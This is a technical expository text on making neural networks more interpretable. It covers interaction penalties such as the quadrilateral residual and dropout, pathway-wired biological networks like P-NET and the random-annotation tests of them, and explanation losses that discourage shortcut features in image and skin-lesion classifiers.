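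- For f = x1x2, Q1 = 2 − 6 − 5 + 15 = 6.
- For f = x1 + x2, Q1 = 3 − 5 − 6 + 8 = 0.

The residual also detects the interaction in ReLU(x1 + x2). For the points (1, 1) and (−3, −3), it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, although the second derivative is zero at all four corners.

Di Cecco proves that, if every combination of input values is allowed, Qi is zero for all pairs of points and all inputs exactly when f is additive. If f is additive, every term in Qi cancels. To prove the converse, one fixes a reference point c and replaces the coordinates of x with those of c, one at a time. Because Qi is zero, each replacement changes f by an amount that depends only on that coordinate. So f(x) equals f(c) plus one such amount for each input, which makes f additive.

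During training, the network minimises

mean squared error + λ × average of Qi².

Each training step pairs the records in the current batch at random and calculates Qi for four randomly chosen inputs. This requires only ordinary evaluations of the network, but it roughly triples the computation needed for training.

Training cannot check every pair of points, so the theorem's guarantee does not fully hold. The penalty acts only on real records and on mixtures that take a single value from another record, so the network may still contain interactions elsewhere. Some mixtures are also unrealistic, such as one that combines the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco to give a point in the Pacific Ocean, and the penalty discourages interactions there too.

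Averaging Qi over many partners while keeping x fixed gives the total contribution to f(x) of all interactions that include input i, whatever their order. Removing interactions also helps with explanation, because once a model is additive, SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs, gives the same answer as the shape functions. But a moderate penalty produces a dense network with small interactions of every order, rather than a model with a short list of pairs that someone could plot.

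### The price on California house prices

Di Cecco tested different values of λ on California Housing, a dataset of 20,433 small census areas. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and predicted each area's median house value, in units of $100,000, from eight inputs. The results are averages over three runs.

| λ | Mean squared error | Average Qi² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
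| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.470 | about 0.0001 |

The weakest penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the error by 2 percent. The typical error went from about $60,800 to $61,500. Removing almost all of the remaining interaction raised the error by 27 percent in total, and the typical error rose to about $68,600. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions in the unpenalised network were redundant, because a nearly additive network could make almost the same predictions.

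The 91 percent reduction may overstate how much the network's ordinary behaviour changed. Three of the inputs are averages per household (rooms, bedrooms and occupants), and a few areas have extreme values for them. Random swaps involving these areas produce very large residuals, which dominate the average residual. Some of the reduction may therefore come from combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

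A second experiment, on California house prices, found the same pattern but a larger loss of accuracy. *Neural Additive Experts* gives each input several small networks and chooses among them according to the other inputs. Its penalty discourages differences between the outputs of the networks for the same input. Once those outputs match, the choice has no effect, so the model is additive. The experiment measured additivity as the share of the variance in each input's contribution that depends on that input alone, averaged over the inputs.

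| Penalty | Additivity | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The step from 0.897 to 1 raised the error more than all the earlier steps together, but reaching 0.897 had already raised the squared error by about 30 percent. Both experiments suggest that removing the last interactions reduces accuracy the most. They differ in how many interactions can be removed before accuracy suffers, possibly because they used different models or different measures of interaction.

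### Smaller datasets

California Housing is hard for additive models because a house's value depends on latitude and longitude jointly. Di Cecco also compared methods on five smaller datasets, this time with networks that had two hidden layers. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over three runs. Errors are comparable only within a row, since each dataset has its own units.

| Dataset (records) | Dense network | Penalised, λ = 1 | Interaction kept | NAM | Best exactly additive model |
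|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (20,433) | 0.282 | 0.328 | 1.6% | 0.388 | 0.338 (trees) |
| Abalone age (4,177) | 4.74 | 4.40 | 2.7% | 5.05 | 4.41 (shared network) |
| Red wine quality (1,599) | 0.534 | 0.448 | 26% | 0.500 | 0.412 (trees) |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 64.2 | 70.4 | 21% | 80.1 | 32.3 (trees) |
| Daily bicycle rentals (728) | 0.373 | 0.377 | 17% | 0.478 | 0.399 (backfitting) |
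| Boston house prices (506) | 9.90 | 10.65 | 22% | 15.91 | 12.13 (backfitting) |

The last column covers three other ways to fit an additive model. The tree method adds up many decision trees that each make a single split, so each tree uses only one input. Backfitting, a classical procedure, refits one curve at a time to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. The shared network method runs one dense network once for each input, holding all the other inputs at their averages, and adds up the results.

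An exactly additive model had a lower error than the dense network on three of the six datasets. The difference on Abalone is within the variation between runs. The improvement on concrete is much larger, but it probably has little to do with additivity, because the NAM and the penalised network both did worse than the dense network, while the trees had half its error. Trees can represent sudden thresholds, such as those for the age of the concrete, more easily than smooth networks can. The comparison did not include trees that could use interactions, which might have done even better.

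The clearest evidence that the penalty itself can improve predictions comes from the wine data. In a separate test with ten runs, a λ of 3 lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454, and every run improved at every setting between 0.3 and 3. In the same test on the concrete data, accuracy improved slightly at λ = 0.3, in eight of ten runs, and fell from λ = 3 upwards. An earlier three-run test showed a larger improvement on concrete, which Di Cecco attributes partly to luck.

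The strongest results for additive models came from three small medical datasets:

- **Heart disease, 303 patients.** The penalised network had an AUC of 0.924, against 0.895 for the dense network. Its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, was 0.354 against 0.642.
- **Diabetes diagnosis, 768 patients.** The AUC was 0.838 against 0.812, and the cross-entropy 0.482 against 0.565.
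- **Diabetes progression, 442 patients.** The squared error was 0.292 against 0.320. A NAM did slightly better, at 0.284.

For the two yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty acted on the log-odds and removed 99.7 percent of the interaction on that scale. According to the paper's text, every additive method beat the dense network on all three datasets, but its table shows one exception, the tree model on diabetes progression, which had an error of 0.332 against the dense network's 0.320.

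Cross-entropy improved much more than AUC on the heart data. This suggests that the dense network ranked patients fairly well but assigned high probabilities to some wrong outcomes, which is common after training for too long on few examples. Stopping earlier might have corrected part of this without penalising interactions. Constraints generally help most when data are scarce, because a flexible network can fit noise.

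### Dropout as an indirect penalty

Neural-network researchers discouraged interactions long before anyone penalised them explicitly. Dropout, a standard technique since 2012, sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Its inventors wanted to prevent units from being useful only alongside particular other units.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) shows how dropout affects interactions of different orders. If dropout removes each input with probability p, all k inputs of an interaction survive with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.5, a single input's effect survives 50 percent of the time, a pairwise interaction 25 percent, and a four-way interaction 6.25 percent. The network therefore learns high-order interactions more slowly. This offsets their greater number, since 25 inputs form 300 pairs but 12,650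 groups of four.

To test this, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on pure noise, where every effect a network learns is spurious. More dropout made the learned effects smaller and reduced high-order interactions the most. They then added real effects to a collection of newsgroup posts. The best dropout rate was 0.375 when the added effect depended on one input, 0.25 for two inputs, and 0.125 for three. The best rate was zero on records of New York bicycle rentals, which contain strong real interactions.

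Dropout penalises a true interaction as strongly as a spurious one of the same order. When dropout acts on the inputs, more data does not remove this bias, whereas enough data can outweigh an ordinary penalty on weights. When dropout acts on hidden units, the k in the formula counts hidden units, so the effect on interactions between inputs is less direct.

*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) also proves that dropout weakens interactions, and then replaces dropout with an explicit penalty on them. The penalty, which resembles the quadrilateral loss, compares the network's output when two groups of hidden units are present, when each group is missing in turn, and when both are missing. The main difference is that it sets units to zero instead of swapping in values from another record.

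They trained an image classifier called AlexNet on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photographs. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose from 66.2 to 70.0 percent, then fell to 64.3 percent at the strongest setting. Dropout reached 67.5 percent. In a related test, they gave some training images the wrong labels. Networks that had memorised these labels showed stronger interactions on the mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones, which supports the idea that some interactions are a form of overfitting.

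### Which interactions survive

Qi is calculated separately for each input, so one can see during training which inputs keep their interactions. Di Cecco expected latitude and longitude to keep theirs longest on the California data. Their interactions were the largest before the penalty took effect, at 0.90 and 0.87, but fell by a factor of more than 1,300. The interaction for the average number of occupants per household was the smallest at first, at 0.011, but it fell only by a factor of six and ended as the largest.

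This single run suggested that an interaction's initial size does not predict whether it survives. But across five repeats on each of four datasets, the rank correlation between initial and final size averaged 0.25, ranging from −0.26 to 0.81. An interaction that starts large is somewhat more likely to survive, but the initial ranking in any one run does not reliably predict which interactions will.

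Di Cecco takes this as a warning about using interactions measured in an unconstrained network to choose which pairs an additive model should include. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment does not test that practice directly, because it measured each input's total interaction and never fitted a model with selected pairs. An interaction can also remain for uninteresting reasons. Occupancy, for example, has extreme values in a few areas, so a handful of records could keep its residual high.

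### From nearly additive to exactly additive

Random sampling limits how far the penalty can go. In the California experiment, the measured interaction stopped falling at about 0.0001. Someone who needs a guarantee has to remove the remaining connections, and Di Cecco does this in four steps, which he calls crystallisation:

1. Train the dense network with a strong penalty, so that it behaves almost additively.
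2. Assign each unit in the first hidden layer to one input. The choice depends on the size of each weight multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that weight.
3. Group the units in the second layer in the same way, and use a mask to set every weight between different groups to zero.
4. Continue training with the mask in place.

The result has the structure of a NAM. Its error on California Housing was 0.395, compared with 0.388 for a NAM trained from scratch, so the procedure did not improve accuracy. It was also fragile on small datasets and is not included in the six-dataset comparison.

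Two of its failures could affect anyone who uses masks. First, interactions reappeared after the mask had removed them. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps a running average of past adjustments to each weight, so it continued to change weights that were supposed to stay at zero. Accuracy looked normal while the departure from additivity grew from 0.000001 to 0.03. Reapplying the mask after every step fixed this. Second, nearly all the units became connected to one input, leaving none for income or location, until Di Cecco limited the number of units per input.

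He also tried to reach the same structure by acting on the weights from the start. Each first-layer unit kept its largest input weight, and training gradually shrank the others. After the same masking and further training, the error was 0.439. A plausible explanation is that shrinking a weight damages the predictions if the network still relies on that weight, while a penalty on interactions lets the network first find a different function that doesn't depend on it. However, the comparison rests on a single run.

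Biology provides better evidence for the same point. Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues (2021), in *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks*, predicted the brightness of a fluorescent protein from mutations at 13 sites. Each site either has the mutation or lacks it, so there are only 8,192 possible proteins. The researchers could run the network on all of them at each training step, calculate the exact size of every interaction of every order, and use the sum of the absolute values as an L1 penalty. This penalty favours having few interactions but does not favour low-order ones.

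With 20 to 100 training proteins, the penalty added more than 0.1 to the share of variance the network explained. Without it, the network needed up to three times as many proteins to reach the same accuracy. L1 and L2 penalties on the weights did not achieve the same accuracy. Tsang and colleagues had likewise found that such penalties failed to keep two pairs of inputs apart. Running the network on every combination becomes impractical above about 25 sites, so Aghazadeh and colleagues use a sample of combinations for longer sequences.

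### Choosing the strength

The squared error and Qi² have the same units, so λ is simply the weight of Qi² relative to the error. At λ = 1, a change that increases the error by 0.01 still lowers the total loss if the average Qi² falls by more than 0.01. The same λ can therefore work for datasets with very different scales. Di Cecco proposes a reference value for each dataset, which is the unpenalised network's error divided by its average Qi². It ranged from 0.18 on California Housing to 4.4 on wine. On every dataset where he tried several values of λ, the most accurate setting was at or below this reference value.

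The usual way to set λ is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. On the five smaller datasets, this did no better than λ = 1. On California Housing, it gave a λ of about 0.06 and lowered the error from 0.328 to 0.301. Di Cecco considers this a failure, because the gain in accuracy came from losing most of the additivity the penalty was meant to provide.

Accuracy does not measure how readable a model is, so choosing the penalty by accuracy alone will lead to a weak penalty or none wherever interactions help. It is therefore better to decide first how much interaction is acceptable and then find the most accurate model within that limit. A λ of 0.1 removed 91 percent of the measured interaction in the smaller network, so even a weak penalty may look impressive by that measure. But the remaining interactions can still be the ones that matter most for the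 predictions.

### Can exact additivity make the curves unreadable?

Di Cecco also argues that a nearly additive model can be easier to understand than an exactly additive one. If the true function contains interactions, an exactly additive model has to approximate them with single-input curves, which may become too jagged to understand.

He supports this with a theorem, published by Andrey Kolmogorov in 1957, that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. But in general those one-variable functions cannot be smooth, and the standard constructions resemble fractals. A model can therefore consist entirely of one-variable functions and still be unreadable. However, the theorem allows functions to be nested, which an additive model does not, so it does not show that a NAM's curves will be jagged.

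His other example is the ExU, a hidden unit that Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) designed for the NAM to fit sudden jumps. He interprets the need for it as a sign that interactions were distorting the curves. *Neural Additive Models* gives a different reason, which is that real data contain jumps, such as sharp changes in hospital patients' risk at particular levels of blood oxygen and bilirubin. Zhang and colleagues report in their review of additive models that later work found ordinary ReLU units seem to perform better in practice.

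Interactions do not always make curves rougher. When the inputs are independent, the best curve for one input averages over all the others, which tends to smooth it. For y = x1x2 + x3x4, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best additive curves are flat, so they are easy to read but do not show the interactions.

The risk is greater when inputs are correlated, as the California data show. In *Neural Additive Experts*, the curves for longitude peak near −122.5 and −118.5, the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. A reader could easily conclude that longitude itself raises prices, when the curve is a proxy for the two cities. Di Cecco found that four quite different additive methods produced similar curves for latitude and longitude where data were plentiful, so the peaks are not an accident of one training method. He did not measure how jagged the curves were,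 but in his plots the unpenalised network produced the most irregular curves for these two inputs.

Those plots are more reliable when interactions are weak. The effect of longitude in a dense network is plotted by varying longitude while holding the other inputs at their averages. If interactions are strong, holding the other inputs at different values gives a different curve, so no single curve describes the effect. In Di Cecco's experiment, the curves for income and house age hardly changed with the penalty, while those for latitude and longitude changed until λ reached about 10 and then settled.

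A nearly additive network also lets readers check how well its curves explain any single prediction. They can add up the curves' values for that input and compare the total with the network's output. A large gap between the two means that something else affected the prediction. An exactly additive model has no such gap, even where the data contain an interaction that it cannot represent.

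## Wiring a network from a known graph

The methods described so far restrict how inputs combine without using any knowledge of what the inputs are. In some fields, experts have recorded such knowledge as a graph, which lists things and the relationships between them. Biologists, for example, keep databases of pathways, which are groups of genes and other molecules that work together on a task in the cell. A network can take its connections from such a graph. Each hidden unit is then named after a gene or pathway and receives information only from the items that the graph links to it.

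### From a list of genes to a mask

Suppose a study measures four genes, A to D. A database lists A and B under "cell cycle", B and C under "DNA repair", and D under neither. The mask has a row for each pathway and a column for each gene:

```
             A  B  C  D
cell cycle   1  1  0  0
DNA repair   0  1  1  0
```

The network multiplies its weights by this mask. If the cell cycle weights for genes A, B, C and D are 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, only the weights for A and B remain. Suppose the remaining weights for DNA repair are 0.4 for B and −0.6 for C. A patient with mutations in A, C and D has the inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the weighted sums are 0.5 for cell cycle and −0.6 for DNA repair. The tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns these into 0.46 and −0.54. The mutation in D has no effect on the prediction, even if D matters in the disease, because the mask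 removes all of D's weights.

Training then adjusts the remaining weights as usual. To find each pathway's contribution, one compares the patient with a reference, such as a person with no mutations, for whom both units are 0. If the output weights are 2 and −1, cell cycle contributes 0.92 and DNA repair 0.54, which add up to the whole difference in output, 1.46. In deeper networks, a method called DeepLIFT passes these contributions back layer by layer, so that the scores in each layer add up to the change in the output.

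### DCell and P-NET

Ma and colleagues introduced the best-known early example, DCell, in 2018. Its hidden layers follow a hierarchy of 2,527 subsystems of a yeast cell. Each subsystem has six units, so its state is six numbers rather than one. According to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, DCell learned to predict the growth rate of mutant yeast by training on millions of genotypes that robots had bred and measured. A later version for cancer drugs, DrugCell, performed about as well as an unnamed network of the same depth and sparsity, according to Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues' 2025 review of 86 papers, *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*.

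Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, applied the idea to patients by training a network called P-NET to tell primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that resist treatment. Each gene unit has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and deletions of that gene. Five layers above the genes represent pathways from the Reactome database, from narrow pathways up to broad biological processes. The masks leave about 71,000 weights, whereas a dense network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

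On data from 1,013 tumours, P-NET reached an accuracy of 83 percent and an AUC of 0.93, better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. On two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73 percent of primary tumours and 80 percent of metastatic ones. Elmarakeby and colleagues also compared P-NET with a dense network that had as many weights, training both on sets of 100 to 811 tumours. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every size, and the difference was statistically significant for sets of up to 500.

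Genes already known to drive prostate cancer, such as *AR* and *TP53*, received the highest importance scores, but so did a less expected gene, *MDM4*. When the researchers disabled *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the cells' viability fell by about 50 to 80 percent. This is good evidence that *MDM4* matters in these cells, but weaker evidence about the pathway units. P-NET makes a separate prediction after every hidden layer and averages them, so the gene layer influences the result directly as well as through the pathways.

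### Causal and independence graphs

Masks can also encode a graph of which variables depend on which. Suppose a network predicts x3 and x4 from x1 and x2, and in the graph x3 depends only on x1, while x4 depends on both. Then no path may lead from x2 to the prediction of x3. A hidden unit that receives only x1 can feed both predictions, but one that receives x2 can feed only the prediction of x4. Chen and colleagues start with a grid of the permitted dependences and split it into one mask per layer, so that the product of the masks has zeros in the same places as the grid.

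Several sets of masks can satisfy the same graph, and the choice affects what the network can learn. If there is one hidden layer and every unit in it reads a single input, x1 and x2 cannot interact in the prediction of x4, even though the graph allows them to. Adding units that read both inputs removes this restriction. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the masks according to an explicit objective, such as the probability that the network assigns to held-out data.

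The hidden units in these networks have no names, unlike those in P-NET, so the masks show only which inputs can affect which predictions.

### Replacing the annotations with random ones

A pathway network has far fewer connections than a dense one, and those connections follow biology. Either difference could explain P-NET's advantage over dense networks. To separate the two effects, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (*Sparsity is All You Need*, 2025) ran 15 published pathway models with their real annotations and again with random ones. In the random version, each pathway kept the same number of genes, but the genes were chosen at random. The researchers ran each version 20 times, with a new 80/20 split of the data into training and test sets each time.

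None of the 15 models performed significantly better with the real annotations, and MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN performed significantly better with the random ones. The table shows these three and three others, with the average score and standard deviation across runs. The C-index is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will survive longer, and R² is the share of variance explained. Higher scores are better.

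| Model | Measure | Real annotations | Random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 ± 0.081 | 0.645 ± 0.086 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.892 ± 0.027 |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 ± 0.062 | 0.974 ± 0.064 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 ± 0.067 | 0.687 ± 0.060 |

The three wins for random wiring are small. The 20 splits reuse the same patients, so the runs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the differences. MPVNN is unusual because it uses genes from a single pathway, and its results varied widely between cancers. Random wiring raised its C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer. Real annotations gave no detectable benefit in any of the 15 models, which is a firmer finding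 than the three wins, although a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed in models whose scores vary as much as PathGNN's.

Caranzano and colleagues made 30 random versions of five models and ran each version 20 times. They found that their original shuffles were typical, so a lucky shuffle does not explain the result.

Caranzano and colleagues then tested whether biology at least gives the right number of connections. For the same five models, they varied the share of connections removed from 60 to 99 percent, choosing the remaining connections at random. (An appendix formula treats these percentages as the share kept, but the rest of the paper treats them as the share removed.) Real annotations usually remove 97 percent or more. The best random level performed significantly better than the annotations in two models, BINN and DeepKEGG, and about the same in the other three. This comparison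 somewhat favours the random networks, because the researchers chose the best level using the test data. They recommend choosing it on separate validation data, like any other setting.

So a pathway network's accuracy can come from sparsity alone, and the usual comparison with a dense network cannot show that the biology helped. Sparsity alone is a plausible explanation because these models have so little data. P-NET's dataset, for example, has about 27 inputs for every patient. In one study in Selby and colleagues' review, removing the biological mask from a drug-response model lowered its accuracy, but it also removed the sparsity.

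Tests that randomise the connections have given different results. Selby and colleagues report that Pedersen and colleagues found a clear drop in performance when they compared P-NET with a randomly connected network. Caranzano and colleagues found a drop of only 0.007 in AUC, well within the variation between runs. The two teams may have randomised the connections differently, since some shuffles change the size of each pathway as well as removing the biological information.

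### What a unit's name shows

Caranzano and colleagues also tested whether real annotations lead to better explanations. Of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked as most important, 21 were related to tumours according to a separate database, compared with 20 when the annotations were random. In PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes received higher importance scores with both real and random wiring. For two other models, the importance rankings from the real and random versions correlated at 0.4 and 0.56.

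These comparisons concern input genes, and shuffling the pathways does not change which gene each input represents. A random network can still detect a gene that predicts the disease through whichever units that gene connects to. Someone who only wants a list of promising genes may therefore not need the pathway annotations, but the result does not show that random networks identify pathways equally well.

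After shuffling, a pathway unit labelled "cell cycle" combines unrelated genes, yet the model predicts just as well. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the original unit measured cell-cycle activity. The mask determines only which genes the unit can receive. Training adjusts how those genes are combined to reduce the error, and the result may reflect one influential gene or a mixture of unrelated signals. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that superposition may be one reason the units do not match the biology.

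### Missing and false connections

A defender of pathway networks can blame the databases. Caranzano and colleagues themselves point out that annotations cover only some genes and a fixed list cannot show how pathways change between cell types or during a disease. An important gene may be missing from the database, like gene D in the example above, so the network cannot use it.

Another option is a hybrid network, which adds unnamed units. Some hybrids place these units in the same layer as the pathways, so that they can receive genes the database leaves out. Others add fully connected layers after the pathways. Selby and colleagues found such layers in 35 of the models they reviewed, often with no explanation of why they were there. In one comparison, networks with two extra layers performed best overall at grouping cells. But an explanation in terms of pathways leaves out any information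 that passes through unnamed units, so how much those units contribute needs to be reported too.

The opposite error, including a connection that does not exist in the cell, may be easier to correct because training can shrink the connection's weight. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues tested this in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (2026), using LEMBAS, a network whose connections represent signals between individual molecules. They added 100 random connections to the known graph and trained 50 networks for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of L2 penalty. In seven of the nine combinations, the false connections ended up with smaller weights than the real ones, relative to the whole distribution of weights.

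This suggests that the real wiring carries useful information in these networks, since training should otherwise affect the two groups in the same way. The evidence was strongest on simulated data, where the known graph is correct by construction. The two failures occurred in the larger of two experiments on immune cells, at the weaker penalties. One of these settings gave the best predictions for that dataset.

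Nordenstorm and colleagues conclude that it is acceptable for designers to include uncertain connections. They also warn that the test compares groups of connections and does not show that any particular one is real. A network could pass the test and still shrink many real connections.

### Importance scores that follow the wiring

Even with a correct graph, importance scores can change when someone retrains the network. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET 50 more times from different random starting weights. The predictions were about as accurate each time, and many scores were similar, but others changed considerably. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the repeats. In another model, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two training runs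 ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

Averaging over many runs reduces this random variation, but some errors are the same in every run. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET on shuffled patient diagnoses, which left nothing real to learn. Its AUC fell to about 0.5, as expected, but some units consistently received high importance scores, on a similar scale to those from the real data. These units tended to be the ones that many paths lead to or pass through. P-NET reduces the scores of units with very many direct neighbours, but this correction doesn't account for longer paths.

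Their correction subtracts a unit's score with shuffled diagnoses from its score with real ones. *AR* and *MDM4* remained important after this correction. *TP53*, a well-established cancer gene, did not, which suggests that its high score came mainly from its position in the graph. The raw scores were also similar for four different cancers, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, these fell to between −0.02 and 0.47, so the corrected scores were more specific to each cancer. Among the papers on 25 earlier models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had trained its network repeatedly and only one had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

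P-NET's group has since studied when its gene scores can be trusted. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) added an artificial effect of one gene to real mutation data. P-NET ranked that gene first whenever it predicted better than chance, but its ranking meant little when it did not.

Effects that depended on combinations of genes were much harder to detect. In a second simulation, stronger combined effects generally improved P-NET's predictions with 10,000 patients but mostly did not with 1,000. Most pathway studies have far fewer than 10,000 patients, so these networks may mainly be adding up the effects of single genes.

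Miller and colleagues also found that explanations can improve when accuracy does not. Adding inherited mutations to the tumour data left P-NET's predictions about as accurate as before, but *BRCA2*, a gene whose inherited mutations contribute to metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th in the ranking of 4,854 genes. Like the comparison of tumour-related features, these tests concern genes, so they don't establish whether the pathway units represent the pathways they are named after.

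### Searching for agreement with experts

Researchers can train many networks and measure how well each one matches expert knowledge, instead of building that knowledge into the wiring. Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, using networks that take DNA sequences as input and predict where proteins attach. Each protein tends to attach to a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif. The first layer of each network contains filters, small grids of weights that slide along the DNA and respond to particular patterns, so one can compare each filter with a known motif.

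Their system, BioNAS, searches for the architecture with the highest reward:

reward = −(prediction loss + λ × dissimilarity).

The dissimilarity is the average distance between each known motif and the filter that matches it best. It influences only which architecture the search selects, whereas the penalties in earlier sections act on the weights during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated DNA with 216 possible architectures, training each one 20 times. They then ran the search 100 times for each of seven values of λ, from 0.001 to 1,000. At 0.001 and 0.01, the search found accurate networks whose filters did not match the motif well. At 10 and above, the filters matched better but the predictions were worse. Values of 0.1 and 1 gave good matches with little or no loss of accuracy. The trade-off arose partly because filters 14 letters wide gave the best predictions,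 while filters 20 letters wide could more easily hold a whole motif.

A good match with a known motif is weak evidence that a network has learned real biology, because the search selected for that match. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated DNA with motifs for three proteins, gave the search only two of the motifs, and checked whether the chosen networks had learned the third. They compared 100 of these networks with 100 others that had the same distribution of prediction losses. The chosen networks matched the withheld motif more closely, whichever of the three it was.

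They also applied the search to real data on proteins that bind RNA, using motifs that other researchers had measured outside living cells. For a protein called U2AF2, the network learned the known motif and the letters AG beside it. AG marks a site where cells cut and rejoin RNA, and U2AF2 binds next to such sites in living cells. The supplied motif did not include AG, so the network must have learned it from the data.

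## Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

Someone who cannot draw a full graph of a problem may still know that a particular input should not matter. For example, a coloured patch on the skin beside a mole does not affect whether the mole is cancerous. But if patches appear only in photographs of harmless moles, a network can reduce its training loss by looking for patches. Researchers call a spurious connection like this a *shortcut*.

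One way to discourage a network from relying on the wrong inputs is to add a soft constraint. Its penalty, called the explanation loss, grows as the network's measured dependence on certain inputs departs from what an expert considers correct. This penalty mainly limits which inputs affect the prediction, whereas the penalties on interactions mainly limit how inputs combine. Methods differ in how they measure dependence.

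### Penalising gradients

The simplest measure is the gradient, which is the slope of the output when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons*, an expert fills in a grid A with a row for each training example and a column for each input. An entry of 1 marks an input as irrelevant to that example. Training then minimises

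Σn −log(probability of the correct class) + λ1 Σn Σd (And × ∂/∂xnd Σk log pnk)² + λ2 Σ θ².

The first and last terms are the standard prediction loss and a standard penalty on the weights θ. The middle term adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes k, takes the slope of that sum with respect to each input d, and squares it wherever A is 1. The expert marks irrelevant inputs rather than relevant ones because a relevant input can rightly have a small slope when the network's predicted probability is near 1 for one class.

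Suppose a model predicts whether a mole is harmless from its shape, x1 (1 for regular, −1 for irregular), and a patch, x2 (1 for present, −1 for absent). In the training data, x1 and x2 are always equal. The predicted probability that the mole is harmless is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and two candidate models are z = x1 + 2x2 and z = 3x1.

For a regular mole with a patch, both models give z = 3, so p is 0.953 and the prediction loss is 0.049. With two classes, the slope for the patch is (1 − 2p) times the patch's weight. In the first model this is −0.905 × 2 = −1.81, which gives a penalty of 3.28. In the second, both the slope and the penalty are 0. If λ1 is 0.1, the total losses are 0.376 and 0.049, so training favours the second model, which gives the patch no weight. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would favour the first, since 1² + 2² is less than 3². The choice changes the prediction for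 a regular mole without a patch, whose probability of being harmless is 0.27 in the first model and 0.95 in the second.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but only 55 percent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the same level the network reached on digits without squares.

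The expert needs to mark only some of the examples. In a test on tiny artificial images with two equally good rules, marking about 5 percent of the examples switched the network from one rule to the other. Fifty examples, or 0.2 percent, were enough if every training step included some of them.

### Penalising the contribution of a group

A gradient treats each input separately, but a single pixel seldom means much on its own. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, instead measure the contribution of a whole group of inputs. Their method, CDEP, splits the network's output score into two parts:

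g(x) = β(x) + γ(x).

Here β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. The method carries both parts through the network layer by layer. If a first-layer sum is 2 × patch + 3 × lesion and both inputs equal 1, the patch's β is 2 and γ is 3. Further rules divide the output of each nonlinear function. The full loss is

prediction loss + λ Σi ΣS |β(xi,S) − target|,

where S runs over the groups of inputs that the user lists for example i. A target of zero discourages the network from using the group.

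Rieger and colleagues applied CDEP to photographs of 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contained coloured patches. A program located the patches by finding regions whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin, a rule that would probably work poorly on darker skin. The researchers then trained the final layers of a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

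The table gives averages over three runs. The F1 score combines the share of malignant lesions that the model finds with the share of its "malignant" predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | F1, images without patches | F1, all images | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
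| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP improved every score, but leaving the patched images out of training produced at least half of the gain in F1. The gradient penalty made the network worse. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented them from trying many settings.

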